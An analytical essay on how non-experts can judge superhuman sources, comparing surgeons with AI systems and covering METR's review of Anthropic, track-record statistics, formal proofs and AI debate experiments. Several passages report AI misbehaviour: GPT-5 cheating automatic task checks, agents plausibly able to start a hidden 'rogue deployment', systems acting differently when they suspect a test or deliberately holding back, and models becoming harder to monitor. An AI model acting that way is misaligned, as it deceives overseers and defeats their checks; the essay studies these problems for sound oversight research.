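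Most of this knowledge stays inside the company unless the company gives outsiders access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. They concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that ran without human knowledge. Customers could not have learned this by using the companies' products.

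Repeated access also lets an outsider compare what a company says with what it knows. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and found that it mostly presented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) thought that a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic relied on had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Someone who had read only the public version would have found it hard to judge how good that evidence was.

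### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of such access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI helping with the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

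METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published benchmark analysis partly explains this uncertainty. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of abilities, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

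The rest is harder to check because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

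A company would make redactions like these whether it was protecting valuable research secrets or hiding something embarrassing, so the redactions alone are weak evidence of which Anthropic was doing. METR's ability to publish unwelcome conclusions is more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been able to control METR's conclusions, it would probably have removed the one about the threshold.

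The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

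The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. A resident near Sellafield would remember such an omission. The next time the company says a figure is below a threshold, readers have reason to ask how far below it is.

Readers who accept METR's estimate of "about twice" are mostly making a transmuted judgement, because they rely on the fact that METR was there, took no money and has criticised Anthropic before. They cannot check whether they would have read the main evidence the same way, even though METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR also said that its practices would not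 have been robust against a developer who was trying to game the review. METR's presence makes deception harder, but a good deal of what it sees is still what the company chooses to show it.

### Which supports weaken

Demeanour is a poor guide to what a source knows, and a worse one when the source is an AI system. A surgeon facing a problem beyond her competence may hesitate without meaning to. A language model's tone is largely a product of its training, and the model can be equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Showing the model's working may not help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning fosters "perceptions of epistemic superiority" and deference. Users may then treat the display as a sign of knowledge whether or not they can follow it.

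Human experts are also careful because they can lose their reputations. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that present AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them the way a scientific community sanctions its members. Their developers can lose customers or be taken to court, so they have a reason to prevent errors that would become public, but much less reason to prevent errors that nobody will ever find.

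The argument from leaks depends on people knowing the secret. If a developer hides a bad test result, some of its employees know, and one of them may talk. But if a model gives subtly wrong advice and nobody at the company has noticed, *n* in the formula is zero, and nobody can leak the problem until someone finds it. Records of what the model did may exist, but they help only if investigators search them. Even deliberate concealment may involve only a small team, closer to the 20 people than to the 10,000.

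Scrutiny by rivals is the kind of support that is easiest to overestimate. The Soviet Union was a good check on the Moon landings because it had a motive to expose a hoax and the equipment to detect one. AI developers have a similar motive to expose each other's false claims, and they can do so when a claim concerns a product that anyone can test. But Anthropic withheld METR's evidence because it might help other developers, so the people best able to find a mistake in it may not see it. When a superhuman source makes a claim that no human expert can check, a rival company's staff must rely on their own AI system, which may share the first one's errors.

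### Expert, instrument or both?

People developed the methods in this section for judging other people, so they may not suit AI systems. There is a popular argument that they do. Ross (2022) observes that we routinely accept the judgements of highly trained specialists as well grounded, although laypeople can't follow their reasoning, and proposes comparing AI with these specialists when deciding how transparent it has to be. On this argument, if a layperson may trust a surgeon whose reasoning he can't follow, he may also trust an equally good AI system whose reasoning he can't follow.

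According to the PhilPeople summary of *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau disputes that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" to which non-experts owe the same blind trust merely because both are somewhat opaque. In the abstract for her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to the "unscrupulous" way in which people present such systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses. A surgeon who is opaque to a patient can still understand the case, answer to a medical board and explain herself to a colleague, whereas an AI system can be opaque to everyone, including the people who built it.

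Majszak and Sartori reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the comparison. The comparison is meant to show that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require it to be an expert. They think Boisseau's objections fail, and suggest that AI is a new case of something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) holds that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who uses a system well can form a "hybrid" with it, which can be an expert. On this view, the householder should assess the surgeon together with the software she uses. That is sensible advice when a surgeon is involved, but it is less helpful to someone who asks a chatbot without an expert's help. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) calls the systems "pseudoexperts" but notes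 that we still have to choose among them much as we choose among human experts.

Both sides have a point, because they are answering somewhat different questions. Boisseau is right that an opaque surgeon and an opaque machine don't justify the same trust. But the householder's trust in his surgeon was always meant to rest on what he could find out about her interests, her honesty and her colleagues' behaviour, and he lacks some of that evidence about a machine. Majszak and Sartori are right that he can have good grounds for relying on something that isn't an expert, as he does with a thermometer.

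Their suggestion that a system can be both instrument and expert also fits the evidence people need. Before relying on either, a patient would want to know when a blood-pressure monitor was last tested against a better one and what a surgeon stands to gain. He has reason to ask both questions about an AI system that gives medical advice, and to ask its developer the second.

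## What does a record of past success show?

The householder could also ask how each surgeon's earlier operations turned out. Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence a novice has for choosing between experts, but he sees a puzzle. To score a surgeon's past answers, the householder has to know which ones were right. That seems to be direct calibration, which he can't use because he has no opinions about hernias to compare with hers. If he instead scores her only on statements a layperson can check, it is hard to see why getting them right would make her an expert.

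### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman's solution is that who can check a statement can change over time. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, and the statement is still esoteric today. It will become exoteric on the day itself, when anyone in the streets of Santa Fe can check it by looking up.

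A novice can therefore wait for the answer and then check who gave it in advance. Goldman argues that if someone repeatedly gets such statements right while they are still esoteric, novices can infer that this person has information and a method that novices lack. They can infer this without knowing what the method is or becoming experts themselves.

Someone choosing an astronomer today can't wait until 2130 to check a prediction, but other expert claims can be checked sooner. Goldman's further examples are repairs to cars, air-conditioning systems and living bodies. An untrained person who couldn't say beforehand what would get the system working again can see afterwards that it works. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do.

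In the earlier formula for agreement, *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the judge's accuracy *p* affected how well a source scored. Once she can see the outcomes, *p* is 1 and the formula reduces to *q*, the source's accuracy. Her ignorance of the subject then no longer affects the score, however much more the source knows.

### What the record has to include

A record of past success helps people judge a source only if they can see the outcomes they care about. A patient can usually tell if his hernia comes back. It can be harder to tell whether an AI agent has succeeded, because the agent can pass a task's automatic check without doing the task properly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Such cases can enter the record as successes unless somebody looks for them.

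The source must also make claims specific enough to turn out false, and make them before anyone knows the answer. "You'll be back at work in a week" is specific enough, but "you'll soon feel better" fits almost any recovery.

A record that leaves out failures or unclear cases can mislead even if everything in it is true. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's September charts of its agents' success rates on research tasks excluded uncertain outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 have no clear result. A chart without the unclear cases would show a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

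The new cases must also resemble the old ones. Imagine a surgeon who succeeds with 98% of simple hernias and 88% of difficult ones, and a rival who succeeds with 96% and 80%. Other doctors send the better surgeon their hardest cases, so 70 of her last 100 patients had difficult hernias, compared with 10 of her rival's. Her overall success rate is therefore 91%, while her rival's is 94%. The householder would choose the wrong surgeon if he compared their overall rates instead of their rates for patients like himself.

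A record of success is evidence of expertise only if the subject can be learned. Waters and Gobet argue in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that true expertise develops only where what people observe is reliably related to what happens next, and where learners get fast and accurate feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Roulette gives instant feedback, but there is nothing to learn from it, so even a gambler with a long and complete record of wins has only been lucky. Waters and Gobet think many real subjects may be closer to roulette than to chess. They cite findings that experts' medium- and long-term political predictions are no better than chance, and that stock pickers rarely do much better.

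### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that one source is right 95% of the time and another 90%, and that the judge wants to find out which is better. She wants no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the two are equally good (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The number of resolved questions she needs from each source is

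*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The judge divides by the square of the gap between the scores, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

A surgeon who repaired 100 hernias a year would need more than four years to build up such a record, and her rival would need the same. Better sources need even longer records. In each row of this table, one source makes half as many errors as the other:

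| Accuracy of the two sources | Questions needed from each | Errors expected from both together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 60 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 65 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 23,500 | 70 |

The judge needs to see roughly the same number of errors from each source, but excellent sources take longer to make them. She can save time by asking harder questions, as long as she will eventually learn the answers.

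Giving both sources the same questions can also help. It makes almost no difference if their errors are independent. But if everyone misses the hardest questions, every question on which the sources differ favours the better one, so about 155 questions are enough to separate sources scoring 90% and 95%. Errors of this kind misled the judge when she rated sources by agreement, but they make her job easier here because she checks the answers against outcomes.

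### A thousand lucky guessers

A judge who looks only at the most successful source needs to know how many others tried. If 1,000 people each predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. That record looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999. The judge can test the winner by asking for ten new predictions, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right again.

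A developer can make the same mistake without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 100 questions, and each version would be right 90% of the time in the long run. The best score will be about 95, purely by luck. If the company publishes only that score, the model will appear to make half as many errors as it does.

A correct answer is less likely to be luck when the question has many possible answers. Goldman's examples are finding the right medicine among tens of thousands and working out the steps for landing a spacecraft on the Moon. If only one medicine in 1,000 works, choosing it by chance is about as unlikely as winning ten coin tosses in a row. But often several medicines work, or the patient would have recovered anyway, and then one success is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

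### Counting wins beyond human level

Games meet these conditions almost perfectly. The rules determine who won, nobody can take back a move, and testers can run thousands of games. Chess players summarise results with Elo ratings, which take into account how strong a player's opponents were. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

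1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player who is 400 points ahead should therefore score about 91%.

In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its list for fast games, with a rating of 3792 and a margin of error of about 10 points. The list covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. RamaChess' *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?* (2026) gives the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent times, as 2882. If the two ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen at his best would be expected to score about half a point in 100 games against Stockfish.

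Subtracting Carlsen's rating from a program's isn't really legitimate, because the programs earned their ratings against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people. A program's rating also depends on the computer and the time allowed. Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 in February 2026 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the starting position varies, but that doesn't mean it was 311 points stronger than the older version. In September 2026 CCRL warned that a program's rating can fluctuate a lot early in testing, and strongly advised readers to look at other lists too.

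Matches against people connect the two scales. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. That result alone was modest evidence, since an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five by luck nearly one time in five. Around the start of 2017, a later version won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. An evenly matched player would have about a one in a billion billion chance of doing that.

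Someone who had never played Go could have counted those wins. Counting wins can also rank two chess programs that are both far stronger than any human, even if no grandmaster can explain why one is better. The evidence justifies following such programs' recommendations, as Waters and Gobet say we would if our lives depended on finding the best move in a chess position and we could consult chess programs.

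But even a superhuman record covers only the kinds of games that opponents have played. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than human professionals. He exploited a weakness that another program had exposed, slowly surrounding one of KataGo's groups of stones with a large loop, and KataGo did not respond in time. Its earlier wins were genuine, but those opponents had not used this tactic.

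### When similar tasks turn out to be different

In ordinary work, the differences between tasks can be just as large and harder to see. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. An outsider might well think of both as "technical work at an AI company" and expect similar results.

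These figures are for success without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The headline summary in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) instead describes the agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks of the second kind. An agent that needs a researcher to step in may still save a lot of time, so the 25% is the relevant number only for someone who wants to leave the agent alone rather than correct it.

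The example shows a weakness in Goldman's solution. A novice can use outcomes to score old answers without understanding them, but deciding whether a new question is like the old ones may take exactly the knowledge he lacks. The householder can read that a surgeon succeeds with 95% of her patients, but he can't tell whether a scar from an earlier operation makes him too different from those patients for the figure to apply. A record divided into narrow categories helps, though someone with technical knowledge must have chosen the categories.

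We can compare different tasks by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, completing 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

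However, length can't capture everything that makes a task difficult. METR's benchmark measures software tasks, and METR acknowledges in its paper that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance in general "remains unclear". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems. Even so, it may be a poor guide to work outside software. The gap between 79% and 25% arose within one company's work, so a forecast that moves from programming to surgery or diplomacy needs separate evidence.

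### Answers that come late or never

The two surgeons disagree about whether the householder needs an operation. If he has one, he will never know what would have happened without it. A trial that randomly assigned patients to have the operation or wait could show which choice works better on average, but not which was right for him. Without such a trial, a surgeon's record of successful repairs doesn't show how many of her patients didn't need the operation.

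Other answers arrive too late to be useful. A repair may fail after five years, by which time the surgeon may have changed her technique or retired. AI systems change faster. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, half the October figure. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase. Either way, the March record was a poor guide to results in October. Anyone who waits five years to find out whether an AI system was right will learn about a system that few people still use.

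A record also becomes more expensive to build as AI systems take on longer tasks. Measuring how long people take to do 430 month-long tasks would require about 36 years of human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A second AI system could mark the answers more cheaply, but the judge would then need a reason to trust its marking.

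### If the source suspects a test

Someone can drive carefully during a driving test and speed on the way home. A test record predicts a source's ordinary behaviour only if the source behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. Suppose one AI system is always careful and another is careful only when it suspects a test. Both may produce the same clean record, and if they do, the record can't help the judge tell them apart, as with the Sellafield spokesman's assurances.

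One remedy is to watch the system in ordinary use as well. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. A system that suspects a test may also behave no differently. To find out, one would need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use, and how it behaves when it doesn't.

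The problem affects records of conduct more than records of ability. A system can't solve a hard problem merely because it knows it is being tested, so a high score obtained without cheating shows that it *can* solve such problems, though not that it will try as hard in ordinary use. A low score is harder to interpret, since a system might deliberately hold back. METR considered this possibility with GPT-5 and judged it unlikely. Results from real work, such as OpenAI's figures, avoid some of these difficulties, but the marking is usually less certain and the tasks are less carefully chosen.

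### From checkable to uncheckable questions

People mostly want to consult a superhuman source about questions whose answers they can't check. A record of past success helps with these only if the source's accuracy carries over from questions whose answers they can check.

A record of past success sometimes clearly gives us good reason to believe a prediction that no one has checked. Astronomers predict the 2130 eclipse in Santa Fe with the same calculations they use for eclipses that people have already watched. The prediction differs from the successful ones mainly in its date, and we understand the motions of the Moon and the Earth well enough to know that another century makes little difference.

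Accuracy on checked answers also carries over to unchecked ones when checking is possible but expensive. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions, and a laboratory could check any of the answers but can't afford to check them all. After the answers are in, the judge picks 300 at random, and the laboratory finds no errors. If the system were wrong on 1% or more of the 10,000, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. This works however superior the source is, and the system can't save its best work for the questions that will be checked, because nobody has chosen them when it answers.

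This argument works only if the questions to be checked are chosen at random from the whole set, which is impossible when some of them can never be checked. If 80% of a source's questions are checkable and it gets 95% of those right, its accuracy on the whole set could be anything from 76% to 96%. Narrowing that range requires a further assumption about the other 20%.

There is also reason to expect lower accuracy on those questions, because the feedback a judge uses to score a source is often the same feedback the source learned from. In Waters and Gobet's example from clinical psychology, therapists quickly see how a patient responds during treatment, so they can become skilled at conducting it. But they are unlikely to get the information they would need to predict which patients will benefit in the long run. A therapist's success at conducting treatment is therefore weak evidence that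 they can predict its long-term benefits, even though both tasks concern the same patients.

AI developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by automatically checking its answers and rewarding the right ones. When an answer can't be checked, they have to rely on something else, such as whether people like the response. A model could therefore become much better at proving theorems without improving as much at giving moral or strategic advice, though its advice could still become more persuasive.

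Recent evidence on AI systems is mixed. Between March and October, OpenAI's success rates rose by 23 percentage points on two-to-four-hour tasks and by 22 on four-to-eight-hour ones, so whatever improved the results on shorter tasks seems to have helped with longer ones too. But the gap between monitoring and writing code shows that success at one task can be a very poor guide to success at another. OpenAI could at least estimate success on all of these tasks. Nobody can directly measure accuracy on questions without known answers, so the closest experiment is to predict a system's results on one kind of checkable question from its record on another, then check the prediction. If such predictions often fail between similar tasks, they deserve even less confidence when nobody can check them.

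Whether trust should carry over therefore depends on why a question can't be checked. If the only obstacle is time or money, and the source uses a method that has worked on similar questions, a good record is strong evidence. If no one has ever received reliable feedback on questions of that kind, the record is weak evidence, and the judge needs other support, such as an argument she can check herself. The householder has good reason to let the surgeon with the better record repair his hernia, but much less reason to think she is right that it needs repairing.

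## What can a weaker judge learn from a stronger source's arguments?

The householder can ask both surgeons for their reasons. One says that hernias like his tend to grow and that a loop of bowel can get stuck in them. The other says that a small, painless hernia often causes no trouble for years and that an operation can leave lasting pain. If he could find out which of these claims are true and how much they matter, he could decide without knowing anything about either surgeon.

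A listener gets what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification* for a conclusion by having good grounds for the premises and seeing that they support it. A novice can rarely do this, because many premises are esoteric and the experts disagree about how strongly the evidence supports each side. He also doesn't know the objections a specialist would raise.

In *indirect argumentative justification*, the listener uses the way people argue as evidence of how much they know. The householder infers from how the surgeons argue which of them knows more, and therefore whose conclusion is more likely to be true. He still lacks that surgeon's reasons for the conclusion, but he has his own reasons to think they are good. Goldman thinks Hardwig overlooked this possibility in calling laypeople's trust in experts blind.

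Direct justification is the more valuable of the two for judging a superhuman source, because a sound check works no matter how much more the source knows. But claims that a weaker judge can check are hard to find.

### Multiplying two numbers

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. It comes from a list that RSA Security published in 1991. Each number on the list is the product of large secret primes, and RSA Security offered cash prizes to anyone who could recover them. RSA encryption depends on recovering such primes being hard.

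*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), the web page that announced the result, contains little except the number and its two 135-digit factors. Anyone can partly check the factors by hand. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. They begin with 6366067 and 6472181, so their product must begin with 412023, as RSA-896 also does. These two checks would miss a mistake in the middle digits, but a computer can do the whole multiplication in a fraction of a second.

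Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is the work one graphics chip does in a year). Nobody could try every prime with up to 135 digits, because there are more than 10^132 of them. The best factoring methods are much more efficient than that, but they still have to search. Someone who is given the two factors can check them with a single multiplication.

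The check doesn't depend on who found the factors or how, so a finder's secrecy about the method is no reason to doubt them. For example, sixteen days earlier, a man named Lu had factored RSA-260, a smaller number on the list. Scientific American reports that he gave very few details of his method, apart from a remark, perhaps a joke, about "good old paper and pencil".

But multiplying the factors confirms only that they are right. It doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, or how safe longer keys are. Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the 2048-bit version is still out of reach for ordinary computers, but a reader can't check that claim by multiplication.

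A claim that something exists is usually easy to check if the source can produce the thing. Suppose a source claims that a list of a million numbers contains three that add up to zero. It can name the three, and the judge can add them. If it instead claims that no such three exist, it has no example to show, so the judge would have to go through the combinations herself or find an argument that rules them all out. Similarly, a surgeon can point to a hernia on a scan but can't point to the absence of every other disease.

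### When the answer is a proof

Computer scientists call the problem of finding those three numbers 3SUM. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and decades of work had improved on it only slightly. Many researchers came to assume that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproved both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

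The evidence for this result is its proof, because nobody could confirm it by timing a computer. For a list of *n* numbers, the new method for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by a factor of about *n*^0.0008. Even if the old method and the new one were otherwise equally fast, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new one was twice as fast.

The main idea came from Claude. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the new algorithm instead, in a session with no human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. Although they had previously tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, they were able to understand, simplify and strengthen Claude's idea.

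Being able to divide the argument into parts helped them. The new part is a way of computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices in fewer steps than writing out the whole product takes. The rest consists of *reductions*, which turn one problem into another. Researchers had devised these years before to argue that the problems were hard, since a fast method for the last problem in the chain would give fast methods for all the others. Now that a fast method for the last problem existed, the same reductions gave fast methods for the rest. Claude had also supplied a reduction, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced it with known ones, which left less new material to check. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) offered a simpler version of the argument that same month.

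Alman and Vassilevska Williams are specialists, and most people couldn't follow even the simplified proof. This is less of a problem with a *formal proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. After the two finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to write out the paper's main results, and all the earlier results they depend on, for a checker called Lean. The formalized results include the new exponents for 3SUM and shortest routes when the inputs are whole numbers, but not the versions for real numbers.

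A program can check a formal proof, so the judge doesn't need to follow the steps or trust their author. She does need to trust the program, but people can test it separately and use it on thousands of other proofs. No other check depends less on the source's honesty or the judge's ability.

She also needs to know whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and formalizes this as "the output is always in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

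The 3SUM theorem needs a definition of a "step". If one step could include arithmetic on numbers of any length, a program could do an enormous amount of work in it, and the theorem might be true but uninteresting. Alman and Vassilevska Williams exclude this by limiting the size of the numbers a computer can handle at once. An expert has to confirm that the definitions in Lean do the same, which takes much less time than reading the proof. This review matters most when the same AI system wrote both the statement and the proof, because the checker compares the proof only with the statement, not with what anyone intended.

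### Ruling answers out

Nobody knows how to express "this patient needs an operation" in the proof language Lean, but people who can't say which answer is right may still know that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what is making a patient ill may be certain that the patient's heart isn't the cause.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to measure the accuracy of an AI system whose answers no single expert could mark. Each question has *K* possible answers, each within one specialist's field. For every question, they ask a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer in her field is right. If she says yes, they know the right answer; otherwise, they know only that this one is wrong.

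They then count how often the AI system avoided the rejected answers. Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *q* the share of rejected answers that it avoided. When the system is right, it always avoids the rejected answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

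*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

which gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four possible answers and the system avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The 90% figure overstates its accuracy because random guessing would avoid the rejected answer 75% of the time.

A rejection contains less information than a right answer, so the researchers need more of them. To estimate this system's accuracy as precisely as 100 right answers would, they need about 386 rejections, or about 1,240 if each question had ten possible answers. Mistakes also matter more than in ordinary marking. With four possible answers, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated accuracy by three points.

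The method gives an average, not a verdict on any one patient. It also assumes that the right answer is on the list and that the specialists are reliable about their own fields. That may be reasonable for a system that outperforms any single doctor only by combining many fields, but it is less reasonable for a superhuman source that knows more cardiology than the cardiologist. If such a system correctly attributed an illness to the heart when no cardiologist would, the cardiologist's rejection would count against the system.

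### Who is winning the argument?

If the householder can't check the claims himself, he could ask the two surgeons to debate in front of him. Suppose the rival has a reply whenever the first surgeon gives evidence for operating, but the first surgeon never has a reply when the rival gives evidence for waiting. The householder can see this even though he can't tell whether the replies are any good. Goldman thinks this *dialectical superiority* is a reasonable, though not conclusive, sign of greater expertise. The rival may have more information, or a better method for using it.

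Goldman distinguishes this from skill in debating, and gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly someone replies. A quick reply may show that a surgeon has already thought about the objection, or only that she has practised public speaking. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Goldman mentions Scott Brewer's warning that people's demeanour is especially unreliable where they can sell it, as the sophists did in ancient Greece and expert witnesses can in court.

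Even counting the unanswered objections requires some understanding. A surgeon may ignore an objection because it is too silly to answer, or respond to a serious one with something irrelevant. The householder can't notice either without roughly understanding the objection. Collins, after decades among gravitational-wave physicists, couldn't judge how serious the gap in Barish's argument was. A judge who understands less than Collins can do little more than count replies, and a surgeon who knows this can reply to everything.

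### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debates of this kind to supervise AI. Two systems would argue in front of a judge who knew less than either, in the hope that each would expose the other's false claims. Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these results before reporting its own.

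Debate did well in experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Its advantage was smaller when the judge could see the passage too, so part of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the evidence rather than from the judge assessing it better. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer, and found smaller gains from debate than in the hidden-passage experiments.

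*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, compares debate with three other games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. It measures the gap in ability between the two systems with Elo ratings, like those used in chess. For any given gap, the weaker system succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

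Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. In their version, one AI model (the proposer) solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the same model (the critic) decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. All had known answers, which the judge never saw.

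The judge's score is the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself before giving a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems | Solved alone by proposer / by judge | Change in judge's score, debate against consultancy | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy / debate |
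|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

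Debate helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them less likely to approve wrong solutions. A judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain whether it benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet it gained as much as a judge that could solve two-thirds of its problems.

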